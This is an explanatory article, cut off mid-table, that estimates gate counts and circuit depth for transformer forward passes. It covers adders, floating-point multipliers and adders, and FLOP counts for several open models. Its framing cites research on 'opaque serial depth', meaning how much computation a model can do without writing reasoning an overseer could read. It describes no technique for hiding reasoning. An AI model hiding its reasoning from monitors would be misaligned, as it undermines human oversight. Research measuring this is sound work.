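# Converting a transformer forward pass into a gate count and circuit depth

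## Circuits, gates and the transformer forward pass

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a whole number, and predicts the next token. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. It consists of additions, multiplications and a few other operations on numbers of limited precision. Digital hardware does all of these with logic gates, so a forward pass can be expressed as a Boolean circuit, which consists only of gates and has a definite gate count and depth.

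Suppose someone gives a model an exam timetable and the rules it has to satisfy, and asks whether the timetable is correct. The model answers "correct" as its next token, without writing any reasoning first, so it reached the verdict in a single forward pass. We can compare the size of the logic circuit the model ran with the size the check requires. If every circuit that does the check for inputs of this length is larger than the model's, the model must be wrong on some of those inputs. A circuit larger than the check needs doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because its gates may compute something else.

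The single pass matters because each token a model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so written reasoning adds more passes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed circuit depth as a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing down anything a human overseer could read. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) revised the measure. Both papers calculated it for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google.

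### What a circuit is

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates with no loops. Bits enter on input wires, each gate computes one bit from its inputs, and certain gates produce the output. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate had its own processor, the running time would be proportional to the depth, and adding more processors would not reduce it.

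Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, which makes 16 different two-input gates. Kulikov, Pechenev and Slezkin (2021), in *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement*, allow all 16, and the counts below use the same convention. Other authors allow fewer, which changes the counts a little. For example, exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, is one gate if all 16 are allowed and four if only AND, OR and NOT are.

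The size of a *function* is the smallest number of gates in any circuit that computes it. This number is unknown for almost every function of interest. Kulikov and colleagues reported that computer search could determine within seconds whether a function has a circuit of up to 6 gates, and sometimes within days for up to 12 gates, but that 13 or more gates was out of reach. Proven lower bounds are also weak. The strongest one they could cite for a family of functions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, was about 3.01 gates per input bit. A gate count for a language model is therefore always the count for one particular circuit, and a smaller circuit may exist.

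Any function has a shallow circuit if there is no limit on size, because the circuit can be a giant lookup table. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore only allow circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the model's parameters, and Sheffield and colleagues set a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates.

### Adding two numbers

Binary addition works like addition on paper. In each column there are two digits, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the column to the right. A full adder takes these three bits and returns the sum digit and the new carry, using five gates:

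- x = a XOR b
- y = a AND b
- sum = x XOR c
- t = x AND c
- new carry = y OR t

With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the gates give x = 1, y = 0, sum = 0, t = 1 and a new carry of 1. The new carry and the sum together form binary 10, or two. The longest path runs through x, t and the new carry, so the depth is 3. Five gates is the minimum. The rightmost column has no incoming carry, so it needs only the first two gates, which form a half adder.

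Chaining one half adder and n − 1 full adders gives a ripple adder for two n-bit numbers, with 2 + 5(n − 1) = 5n − 3 gates. It is small but deep, because a carry may have to pass from the first column to the last.

A tree-shaped adder avoids the wait. Each column generates a carry (y = 1), passes on an incoming one (x = 1), or does neither, and the same description fits a block of columns. Two neighbouring blocks can be merged into one, which generates a carry if the upper block generates one, or if the lower block generates one and the upper block passes it on. The merged block passes on an incoming carry if both blocks do. This rule takes three gates at depth two, and it is associative, so the blocks can be merged in pairs, then in fours, then in eights. *Binary Adder Circuits of Asymptotically Minimum Depth, Linear Size, and Fan-Out Two* (Held and Spirkl, 2015) gives depth 2 log₂ n and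 size 4n log₂ n for the Kogge-Stone adder, the best-known adder of this type. Its depth is not the minimum either. *Constructing Depth-Optimum Circuits for Adders and AND-OR Paths* (Brenner, Hermann and Silvanus, 2020) computes the lowest depth that AND and OR gates allow.

| Width n | Ripple adder, gates | Ripple adder, depth | Kogge-Stone, gates | Kogge-Stone, depth | Lowest possible depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
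| 8 bits | 37 | 14 | 96 | 6 | 5 |
| 16 bits | 77 | 30 | 256 | 8 | 6 |
| 32 bits | 157 | 62 | 640 | 10 | 8 |
| 64 bits | 317 | 126 | 1,536 | 12 | 9 |

The depths cover only the computation of the carries. Forming x and y at the start and the sum digits at the end adds a level or two.

At 32 bits, the same function has a circuit of 157 gates and another with four times the gates and about one-sixth the depth. Pairing the first circuit's size with the second's depth would describe no circuit in the table. The conflict fades for numbers much wider than 32 bits, since Held and Spirkl construct adders whose size grows in proportion to n while their depth approaches log₂ n.

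Published depths for transformers mostly use more powerful gates than these, and a depth means little unless the kind of gate is stated. In Sheffield and colleagues' work, a gate can compute any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one. One such gate can add two 32-bit integers, apart from the final carry, and addition needs far fewer Boolean gates than most functions do. Almost all functions of n bits need on the order of 2ⁿ/n Boolean gates, which for 64 input bits is roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ for each bit of output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use gates that work on real numbers. Each gate can add two numbers, multiply them, take the larger, or apply a function such as a square root to one number. Theorists often prefer the threshold gate, which takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 when their weighted sum reaches a set value. With threshold gates, the depth of a forward pass need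 not grow with the length of the input, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) recounts.

### One input length, and every gate every time

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a 32-bit adder cannot add 33-bit numbers. To describe a method that works at every input length, theorists use a circuit family, which has one circuit for each length. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, point out that if the circuits in a family may be unrelated to each other, the family can decide problems that no computer program can, such as variants of the halting problem. Theorists usually prevent this by requiring that one simple program can print the circuit for any length. A trained transformer meets the intent of this requirement, because it uses the same weights at every length up to its maximum.

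For a language model, the input length is the number of tokens. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 (2¹⁸) tokens, so each token takes 18 bits. A 1,000-token prompt needs 18,000 input wires, and the 1B model's maximum of 32,768 tokens needs 589,824. Any gate budget therefore has to specify a context length.

A circuit has the same gates for every input. A chip can reuse one multiplier, but in a circuit every multiplication needs its own gates, even when the same layer is repeated at different token positions. A circuit also computes both branches of an "if", where a program would run only one, and then uses three more gates for each bit of the result to select between them.

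How much this matters depends on whether position or data determines what is skipped. In Gemma 3 1B, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and in 22 of the 26 layers only to those within a window of 512. Those tokens depend only on position, so the circuit's designer leaves out the gates for the rest. In a mixture-of-experts model, the skipping depends on the data. The model replaces one block of each layer with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. A chip does the arithmetic for only those 3.8 billion, but a circuit has to contain either all the experts, with nearly seven times as many weights, or extra gates that fetch the chosen weights, which then no longer count as constants.

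### The steps of a forward pass

The forward pass begins with the embedding, which uses each token number to look up one row of a large table. That row is a vector, with 1,152 numbers in Gemma 3 1B, that represents the token. The vectors then go through the layers in order. Each layer computes two corrections to each vector and adds each one to the existing vector, a step called residual addition. The first correction comes from attention, which carries information from one token position to another. The second comes from a feed-forward block, which treats each position separately.

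A normalisation step before attention divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, to keep the numbers in a reasonable range, and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Three projections then produce a query, a key and a value. Each projection multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, so each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers. The model does this in several heads in parallel, four in Gemma 3 1B. For every token in view, each head computes the dot product of the current token's query and that token's key by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. This dot product is the attention score, which determines how much that token counts. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The head's result is the sum of the values multiplied by these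 weights, and an output projection combines the results of all the heads into a vector of the original width.

The feed-forward block makes two projections into a much wider space, applies the smooth function GeLU to one of them, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and projects the product back down. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and applies a projection that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In the timetable example, the verdict is "correct" if the token "correct" has the highest score.

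The table gives the sizes for Gemma 3 1B, from the step-by-step lists of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Sheffield and colleagues.

| Step | Size in Gemma 3 1B | What multiplies what |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | picks one of 262,144 rows | scaling by a constant only |
| Normalisation | 1,152 numbers | data by data, then data by fixed factors |
| Query, key and value projections | sums over 1,152 inputs | data by fixed weights |
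| Attention scores | sums over 256 products | data by data |
| Softmax | up to 512 or 32,768 scores | division of data by data |
| Weighted sum of values | up to 512 or 32,768 terms | data by data |
| Output projection | sums over 1,024 inputs | data by fixed weights |
| Feed-forward, up | two sets of 6,912 sums over 1,152 inputs | data by fixed weights |
| GeLU and gating | 6,912 products | data by data |
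| Feed-forward, down | sums over 6,912 inputs | data by fixed weights |
| Residual addition | 1,152 additions | nothing |
| Output over the vocabulary | 262,144 sums over 1,152 inputs | data by fixed weights |

Gemma 3's additions include a second normalisation after each block and another on the queries and keys. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes the same kind of layer, except that most of the models reuse keys as values in the layers that attend to the whole context.

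The last column of the table matters for the gate count because the model's weights are fixed by the time it acts as a checker, so the circuit can treat them as constants, or hardwired weights. Multiplying a binary integer by a constant 4 takes no gates, only wires that shift each bit two places to the left, and multiplying by 0 removes the product altogether. Attention scores don't allow these savings because both factors depend on the prompt. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in How To Scale Your Model, makes the same distinction by counting parameters for the projections but none for the two attention products. Sheffield and colleagues use this distinction to reduce depth. They absorb multiplications by constant weights into the first level of additions, and allow a separate level of gates for the products in the attention scores. They also absorb the rotation that Gemma applies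 to queries and keys to mark their place in the text, since the angle is constant at any given position.

### How the numbers are stored

The numbers in all these steps are not integers but floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation. Such a number has a sign bit, an exponent field that sets its scale, and a significand field that holds its digits. For ordinary values the number is

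(−1)^sign × 1.significand × 2^(exponent − bias)

where the bias is a constant that lets the exponent field stand for negative powers as well. The digit before the point is always 1, so the format does not store it. (An exponent field of all zeros is the exception, for zero and the very smallest numbers.)

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 |
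| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In binary, −6.5 is −110.1, or −1.101 × 2². BF16 stores it with a sign bit of 1, an exponent field of 10000001 (129, the exponent 2 plus a bias of 127) and a significand field of 1010000. BF16 covers the same range as FP32 with far fewer significant digits. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, and in practice a block of FP4 numbers shares a common scale factor.

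A model may use more than one format in the same pass. In the Gemma 3 1B circuit of Sheffield and colleagues, the vectors that enter the projections are in BF16, so a vector of 1,152 numbers occupies 18,432 wires. The partial sums of the attention scores are in FP32. Floating-point addition uses the integer adder described earlier, but it also has to line up the two exponents before adding and round the result afterwards.

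Because of rounding, the order in which a circuit adds numbers can change the result. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. A circuit that sums a long column of numbers in a tree can thus compute a slightly different function from one that sums it from left to right, even with the same weights and prompt.

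## Which function is converted, and how many arithmetic operations it takes

We have to make several choices, including the order of the additions, before a model corresponds to one particular function, and so to one particular circuit. The choice of what the circuit takes as input matters more. "One forward pass" can mean either of two functions, depending on the input, and for Gemma 3 1B with a full context, one needs over 20,000 times as many arithmetic operations as the other.

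### One new token or the whole context

A transformer answers a prompt in two phases, which How To Scale Your Model calls prefill and generation. In prefill, the model runs all the tokens of the prompt through its layers. Later tokens can't change the keys and values at earlier positions, so the software stores these in memory, in the key-value cache. To generate a token, the model then computes only the newest position and looks up the keys and values of all the others.

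The first function takes one token and the stored keys and values of every earlier position, and returns a score for each token in the vocabulary and one more set of keys and values. The second function takes the T tokens of the context, with nothing stored in advance, and returns the scores for the next token.

Keys and values require far more input wires than tokens do. In Gemma 3 1B, each position has a key and a value of 256 numbers each in every layer. With a context of 32,768 tokens, the four layers that attend to the whole context and the 22 with a window of 512 hold about 73 million numbers in total. In BF16 that is 1.2 billion input wires, compared with 589,824 for the tokens.

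For a model that checks a timetable, the second function is the right one. A circuit for the check starts from the bits of the timetable, so a fair comparison starts the model from the tokens. Starting from the stored keys and values would leave out computation the layers have already done. The layers may have detected halfway through the prompt that two exams clash and recorded this in the values at that position, in which case the final step only has to retrieve the answer.

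The price is that the second function needs the work of every position, and its operation count grows with T. There are two small savings. Only the last position needs scores over the vocabulary. And in the last layer, the earlier positions only have to supply keys and values, so the circuit can leave out their queries and feed-forward blocks, which for Gemma 3 1B saves just under 4% of the work. (Training uses a third function, which predicts the next token at every position at once. For Gemma 3 1B that costs over 40% more, because the output projection is so large.)

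Reading a prompt token can take fewer operations than generating a token, so multiplying the operations per generated token by the prompt length can overestimate the count for the prompt. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 20 encoder layers followed by 20 decoder layers, in which most prompt tokens skip most of the decoder. The decoder gets its long-range keys and values from the encoder's output. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token to read the prompt and 16 billion to write, so the multiplication would give about twice the correct count.

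### Constant weights, and how exact the copy has to be

The weights can be constants in the circuit or inputs to it. If they are inputs, the function takes both the weights and the prompt, so one circuit works for every model with the same layout. For Gemma 3 1B, this would add 16 billion input wires, and every product would need a full multiplier.

Turning an input into a constant can never make a circuit larger. A two-input gate with one constant input passes the other input on, inverts it or ignores it, and the next gate can absorb any of these. A gate count with the weights as inputs is therefore also an upper limit for the circuit with hardwired weights, which is the version that matters for a checker.

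The other choice is between a bit-exact circuit, which reproduces every score to the last bit, and one whose outputs match in every way that matters. Many models don't have a bit-exact function to copy. To keep a chip busy, software often splits a long sum between processors. The split can depend on how many other requests the software is handling, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores at different times.

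*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the changes needed to make each token's output identical to the last bit wherever the token falls in a batch of requests. The developers replaced the standard library for matrix multiplication and mostly stopped splitting the sums in each multiplication. For attention, they wrote one program that handles a sequence on a single processor and another that spreads it over several, and made the second add numbers in the same order as the first. Software like this gives a bit-exact circuit a definite function to reproduce.

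Sheffield and colleagues chose the looser standard. Their circuit can add numbers in a different order, round differently or drop quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits), as long as the model's outputs don't materially change. A different model that does equally well on benchmarks, such as a shallower network trained to imitate the original, doesn't count.

"Materially" leaves some room for judgement, which can matter for a checker. If "correct" and "incorrect" have nearly the same score, a change in rounding can flip the verdict. Suppose someone proves that no circuit of a given size can do a certain check, and the looser circuit is below that size. The looser circuit must then fail on some input, but the model could give a different verdict on that input. A strict conclusion about the model therefore requires a circuit that gives the same verdict as the model on every input.

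Sheffield and colleagues hardwire the weights, but they would want them supplied as inputs if they used 256-bit gates in place of 32-bit ones. A single 256-bit gate could compute a whole learned component that has few inputs and outputs. Boolean gates are too small for this to be a problem.

Since one 32-bit gate can do one FP32 operation, they equate their cap of 10²⁶ gates with 10²⁶ FP32 operations, or around 3 × 10²⁷ in FP4. They chose a fixed number over the polynomial limit of Brown-Cohen and colleagues because "polynomial" is defined only for a family of ever larger networks, and they wanted a definition that works for a single model. They think the exact number matters little because complexity theorists doubt that a moderate increase in circuit size generally reduces the required depth by much. They think the cap is probably about a million times higher than current frontier models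 need, though a swarm of communicating agents might require a higher one.

### Three models as examples

Gemma 3 1B is small and uses all its weights for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, one of medium size and one with 1.6 trillion parameters.

| | Gemma 3 1B | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 36 | 61 |
| Width | 1,152 | 2,880 | 7,168 |
| Heads × size of each | 4 × 256 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 512 |
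| Total head width | 1,024 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Active parameters | 1.0 billion | 5.13 billion | 49 billion |
| Total parameters | 1.0 billion | 116.83 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Number format | BF16 | MXFP4 for expert weights, 16 bits for the rest | FP4 for expert weights, FP8 and BF16 for stored keys and values |
| Maximum context | 32,768 | 131,072 | 1 million |

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 302 million embedding parameters and 698 million others for Gemma. The layer count, width and format come from Sheffield and colleagues. A single embedding table with 262,144 rows of 1,152 numbers accounts for all 302 million embedding parameters, so the model must use the same table for input and output. The other 698 million parameters match the dimensions only if the four heads in each layer share one key and one value.

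The figures for gpt-oss-120b come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each layer has 128 experts, of which four process each token. MXFP4 is a version of FP4 that takes 4.25 bits per weight, including the shared scale factors. The model card doesn't list a format for the weights not stored in MXFP4, but the published file size of 60.8 GiB is consistent with 16 bits each. The experts account for about 70% of the active weights.

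Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 selectable experts, six of which process a given token, and one more expert that processes every token. The selectable experts multiply FP4 weights by FP8 data. In each layer, the six used for a token together contribute to about half of the model's 49 billion active weights.

### Two operations per weight

Each of the two projections that widen the vector in Gemma's feed-forward block has 1,152 inputs and 6,912 outputs. Each output is a sum of 1,152 products, which takes 1,152 multiplications and 1,151 additions. Each of these projections has about 8 million weights and takes about 16 million FLOPs, or two per weight. Every other projection in the model also takes about two FLOPs per weight, so a token takes about 2P FLOPs, where P is the number of active parameters.

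Published figures can differ from this by a factor of two or three because they define a FLOP differently or include training. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts a multiply-accumulate as two FLOPs, as chip makers usually do, but warns that some measuring tools count it as one. *How To Scale Your Model* mostly lists operation counts for training, which takes six FLOPs per weight per token: two for the forward pass and four for working out how to adjust the weights.

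The embedding is an exception, since looking up a row takes no arithmetic. The final projection onto the vocabulary does take arithmetic, so OpenAI counts its parameters as active but leaves out the embedding's. The whole-context function runs this projection only once, so for long prompts we can subtract its parameters from P, which leaves 698 million for Gemma 3 1B and 4.55 billion for gpt-oss-120b.

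Attention adds a second term, because its products involve no weights. At position t, each head takes the dot product of its query with t keys and then adds up t values. If the head has size H, each of these steps takes about 2tH FLOPs. Adding up all the heads in a layer gives 4at, where a is the total head width from the table. The sum of t over all positions from 1 to T is about T²/2, so one layer costs 2aT² over the whole context. With L layers:

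- whole context: 2PT + 2LaT²
- one new token at context length T: 2P + 4LaT

The number of multiplications in attention doesn't depend on how many query heads share a key, because each head still computes its own dot products. Sharing can make attention much faster, though, so running times are a poor guide to gate counts. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) considers a hypothetical model in which eight query heads share each key. Giving every head its own key multiplies the attention time that grows with context by eight, because the chip has to fetch eight times as much from memory.

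The formulas leave out normalisation, softmax and the smooth function in the feed-forward block. These add few operations. In Gemma 3 1B, for example, softmax takes one exponential for every 1,024 FLOPs of attention, and in gpt-oss-120b it takes one for every 256. An exponential needs many more gates than an addition, but exponentials would dominate the gate count only if each needed hundreds of times as many.

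### When attention overtakes the weights

The two terms for the whole context are equal when T = P/(La). In a model with typical proportions, the total head width equals the width D and the feed-forward block is four times as wide. Each layer then has 16D² weights, and attention takes more operations than the weights do once T exceeds 16D. How To Scale Your Model gives a threshold of 8D, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000, because its formula counts every pair of positions, including those where the second token comes after the first. A circuit can leave those pairs out, which raises the threshold to about 128,000 tokens.

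This holds for dense attention, where every layer attends to the whole context. With a sliding window of w tokens, a layer takes at most 4awT FLOPs, which is proportional to T rather than T². In gpt-oss-120b, every second layer has a window of 128 tokens. If all its layers were dense, attention would take more FLOPs than the weights beyond about 31,000 tokens. The windows raise this threshold to about 61,000. The hypothetical model in *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* also alternates windowed and dense layers, and removing its windows doubles the part of its attention time that grows with context, as the formula predicts.

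Only four of the 26 layers in Gemma 3 1B are dense, so the crossover would come at about 165,000 tokens, five times the model's maximum context length. If all 26 layers were dense, it would come at about 26,000 tokens.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses two kinds of compressed attention, in roughly equal numbers of layers:

- One kind merges the keys and values of every 128 tokens into a single entry and attends to all the entries.
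- The other merges every four tokens. A small scoring component called an indexer then rates all the entries, and the full-sized heads attend only to the best 1,024.

Both kinds of layer also attend to the last 128 tokens without compression. The operation count still has a small term in T², because the indexer rates every entry and layers of the first kind attend to all of their entries. With 30 indexed layers and 31 of the other kind, this term is about 93,000 × T². Dense attention with heads of this size would take 8 million × T² operations, which would exceed the operations for the weights at only 12,000 tokens, although probably no one would build such a model. With compression, the crossover is at about 940,000 tokens, close to the maximum context.

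*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOPs per new token that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs, even though it has more active parameters (49 billion against 37 billion). The developers weighted the operations by number format, so the 27% isn't a ratio of plain operation counts.

A sliding window reduces the gate count as well as FLOPs. The indexer doesn't reduce the gate count in the same way, because its choice depends on the data, like a router's, and the circuit must handle any choice.

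The next table applies all this to the three models. It counts the work a chip does, with only the chosen experts and entries.

| | Gemma 3 1B | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new token at maximum context | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Whole context, 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹² | 9.3 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Whole context, 32,768 tokens | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ |
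| Whole context, maximum length | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Share of attention at maximum length | 18% | 68% | 51% |

At 1,000 tokens, attention accounts for only 2 or 3% of the operations in all three models, so 2PT is a good enough estimate. Unless the timetable is very long, the number of active parameters is nearly all we need to know.

### Closed models

The developers of the leading closed models don't publish parameter counts, layer counts or widths, so we have to use estimates. The best-known estimate is for an old model, GPT-4. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported in July 2023 that GPT-4 uses about 280 billion parameters per token, out of a total several times as large. OpenAI did not publish the figure.

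One can also roughly estimate a model's active weight count from its speed. To generate each token, the hardware has to read all the active weights from memory. A chip that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second can read 280 billion 16-bit weights fewer than four times a second, so a model that generates four or more tokens a second must have fewer active weights, use a shorter number format or run on several chips. Since developers don't say how many chips serve a request, this method gives only a loose limit.

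A total parameter count would not determine the operation count either, because a model may use only some of its parameters on each token. The hypothetical model in *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* is gpt-oss-120b scaled up to 5 trillion parameters, with 96 layers, a width of 8,192 and 256 experts per layer. It was designed for testing hardware, not as an estimate of any real system. Each token uses only four experts per layer, so the stated dimensions imply roughly 90 billion active parameters, less than a third of the GPT-4 figure.

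A reasonable range for a closed frontier model is 100 billion to 1 trillion active parameters and 1 to 10 trillion in total. The lower active count is about twice DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and the upper is three to four times the estimate for GPT-4. This range is a judgement, and a model outside it would not be very surprising. The active counts give 2 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹² FLOPs per token before attention. The total is 7 × 10¹⁵ to 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for a context of 32,768 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁸ for a million. Sheffield and colleagues' remark about their cap implies a need for up to about 10²⁰ 32-bit gates, which leaves room above this range for attention and for the experts that a chip would skip.

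## How many gates one arithmetic operation costs in each number format

Nearly all the FLOPs in a forward pass come from multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The number of gates in a multiply-accumulate depends on the number format. The multiplier shrinks roughly with the square of the number of significant digits, but the adder hardly shrinks in shorter formats because hardware usually keeps the running sum in FP32. In BF16 and shorter formats, most of the gates are therefore in the adder.

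### Multiplying

A floating-point multiplier multiplies the two significands, adds the two exponents and sets the sign with a single XOR. In the longer formats, nearly all the gates operate on the significands. Let p be the number of binary digits in the significand, including the unstored leading 1, so p is 24 for FP32. FP16, an older 16-bit format with 5 exponent bits and 10 stored significand bits, has p = 11.

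Long multiplication in binary works as it does on paper. Each digit of one factor multiplies each digit of the other, and one AND gate does each of these small products. That makes p² AND gates, whose outputs form p rows of p bits, each row one place further left than the row above. The circuit then adds up the rows. Each full adder turns three bits into two, so it leaves one bit fewer to deal with. The product has 2p bits, so getting from p² bits to 2p takes p² − 2p = p(p − 2) full adders, whatever the order. Half adders don't reduce the number of bits, but the usual layout needs p of them at the ends of the rows. With five gates per full adder and two per half adder, the total is

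p² + 5p(p − 2) + 2p = 6p² − 8p

Take FP8 in its E4M3 version, where p = 4, and multiply 1.101 by 1.011 (1.625 by 1.375 in decimal). Without the points, this is 1101 × 1011, or 13 × 11:

```
    1101
   1101
  0000
 1101
--------
10001111
```

Computing the 16 digits in the four rows takes 16 AND gates. Adding the second row to the first takes two half adders and two full adders, and adding each of the other two rows takes one half adder and three full adders. The four half adders have 8 gates in total and the eight full adders have 40, so the multiplier has 64 gates. The result is 143, or 10.001111 in binary with the point back in place. Because this value is larger than 2, the circuit also has to move the point one place and add 1 to the exponent.

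| Format | p | AND gates | Full adders | Half adders | Total gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 528 | 24 | 3,264 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 99 | 11 | 638 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 48 | 8 | 320 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 64 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The factors can also have different lengths. An FP4 weight times a BF16 number needs a 2-by-8 multiplier, which has 50 gates by the same reasoning.

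Gate counts for real designs are close to the formula. *Implementation of a 8-bit Wallace Tree Multiplier* (2025) describes a multiplier with 183 AND, 52 OR and 119 XOR gates, a total of 354 compared with 320 from the formula. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) reports results from Yosys, an open-source program that turns hardware descriptions into gates. These results imply about 75 gates for a 4-bit multiplier and 390 for an 8-bit one, around 20% above the formula.

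*Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (2024) estimates 584 gates for an FP16 multiplier and 325 for an E4M3 multiplier. It counts each XOR as four NAND gates, which raises both figures, but its FP16 figure is still too low even by its own way of counting. It allows only 18 full adders for multiplying the FP16 significands. Each full adder removes one bit, so 18 of them can reduce the 121 partial-product bits only to 103, not to the 22 bits of the product.

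Handling the exponents takes fewer gates than multiplying the significands, except in the shortest formats. In BF16, adding the exponents takes an 8-bit adder with 37 gates. Both exponent fields include the bias, so the circuit subtracts it once, which takes about 15 more. Normalizing the product takes three gates for each of its 16 bits. With the 320 gates for the significands, the whole multiplier has about 420. *Jack Unit* (2025) provides a check on this total. In the multipliers it examines, the significand circuitry takes up 73.3% of the area in BF16 and 53.8% in FP8. Dividing the significand gate counts, 320 for BF16 and 64 for FP8, by these shares gives totals of 437 and 119 gates.

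### Adding

Floating-point addition takes more steps than multiplication, because the circuit has to line up the two numbers before adding them. To add 0.75 (1.1 × 2⁻¹) to 6.5 (1.101 × 2²), it shifts the smaller number's significand three places to the right, which gives 0.0011 × 2². The sum is 1.1101 × 2², or 7.25. Subtraction can also cancel the leading digits. Subtracting 6.25 from 6.5 leaves 0.0001 × 2², so the circuit has to find the leading 1 and shift the significand four places to the left.

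The table counts the gates for two FP32 numbers in a design that favours size over depth.

| Step | What the circuit does | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Order | compares the two numbers, ignoring signs, and swaps them if the second is larger | 245 |
| Difference | subtracts the smaller exponent from the larger | 37 |
| Align | shifts the smaller number's significand to the right | 410 |
| Add | adds or subtracts the significands | 160 |
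| Normalise | finds the leading 1 and shifts it to the front | 450 |
| Round | corrects the exponent and rounds to 24 digits | 110 |
| Total | | about 1,400 |

The comparison can treat the exponent and significand as one 31-bit integer, since the exponent occupies the high bits. It needs only the carries of a subtraction, which take four gates per bit. Swapping also takes four gates per bit: one XOR to check whether the two bits differ, one AND with the swap signal, and one XOR for each of the two outputs.

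The two shifts account for most of the adder's gates. The shift distance depends on the inputs, so the shifter has five stages, which move the significand by 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 places. A shift of 13 places uses the stages for 8, 4 and 1. Each stage needs three gates per digit to select between the digit's old and new places. There are 27 digits, including three extra digits for correct rounding, so a shifter has up to 5 × 27 × 3 = 405 gates. To find the leading 1, the circuit checks at each stage whether the front digits are all 0 and shifts if they are. Handling infinities and error codes would add perhaps a hundred gates.

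Adders in fast chips often predict the position of the leading 1 instead of finding it after the addition. *Design and implementation of an out-of-order execution engine of floating-point arithmetic operations* (2021) contrasts the two designs. Prediction can run alongside the addition, which shortens the longest path but needs more gates.

The adder has about 1,400 gates whatever the format of the factors. An FP8 product has only eight significant digits, but the running sum has 24, and either may need shifting after the swap. *MFSA* (2026) describes a unit that accepts FP32, FP16, BF16, FP8 and FP4 factors and always adds the products in FP32. In such a unit, addition accounts for about 30% of the gates of a multiply-accumulate with FP32 factors, 75% with BF16 and over 90% with FP8.

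van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference*, counted two-input gates for the same kind of unit and compared it with INT8, which multiplies 8-bit integers. Their FP8 unit with an FP32 sum needs 183% more gates than the INT8 unit, and with an FP16 sum it needs 53% more. An 8-bit multiplier with a 27-bit integer adder, the size they assume, has about 450 gates. Their ratio then gives about 1,270 for FP8 with an FP32 sum, compared with roughly 1,500 from the table.

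Using fewer bits for the sum would save more gates than using fewer bits for a factor. *Online Alignment and Addition in Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (2024) reports that a conventional adder for 32 numbers takes up 60% less area in BF16 than in FP32, and 81% less in E4M3. But shortening the sum can change what the model computes. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) reports that the accuracy of ResNet18, an image classifier, fell from 69.75% to 57.09% when its sums stored only 7 significand bits. Further training made 12-bit sums workable, but it also changes the weights, so the smaller circuit no longer computes the original model.

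### Circuits from secure computation

The largest public collections of ready-made arithmetic circuits come from secure computation, in which several parties compute a function of their combined data without revealing their data to each other. The first four rows below come from one such collection, *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*. The last four come from *Automated Synthesis of Optimized Circuits for Secure Computation*, by Demmler, Dessouky and colleagues, who produced their collection with commercial chip-design software. Depth counts only the AND gates along the longest path.

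| Circuit | AND gates | XOR gates | AND depth |
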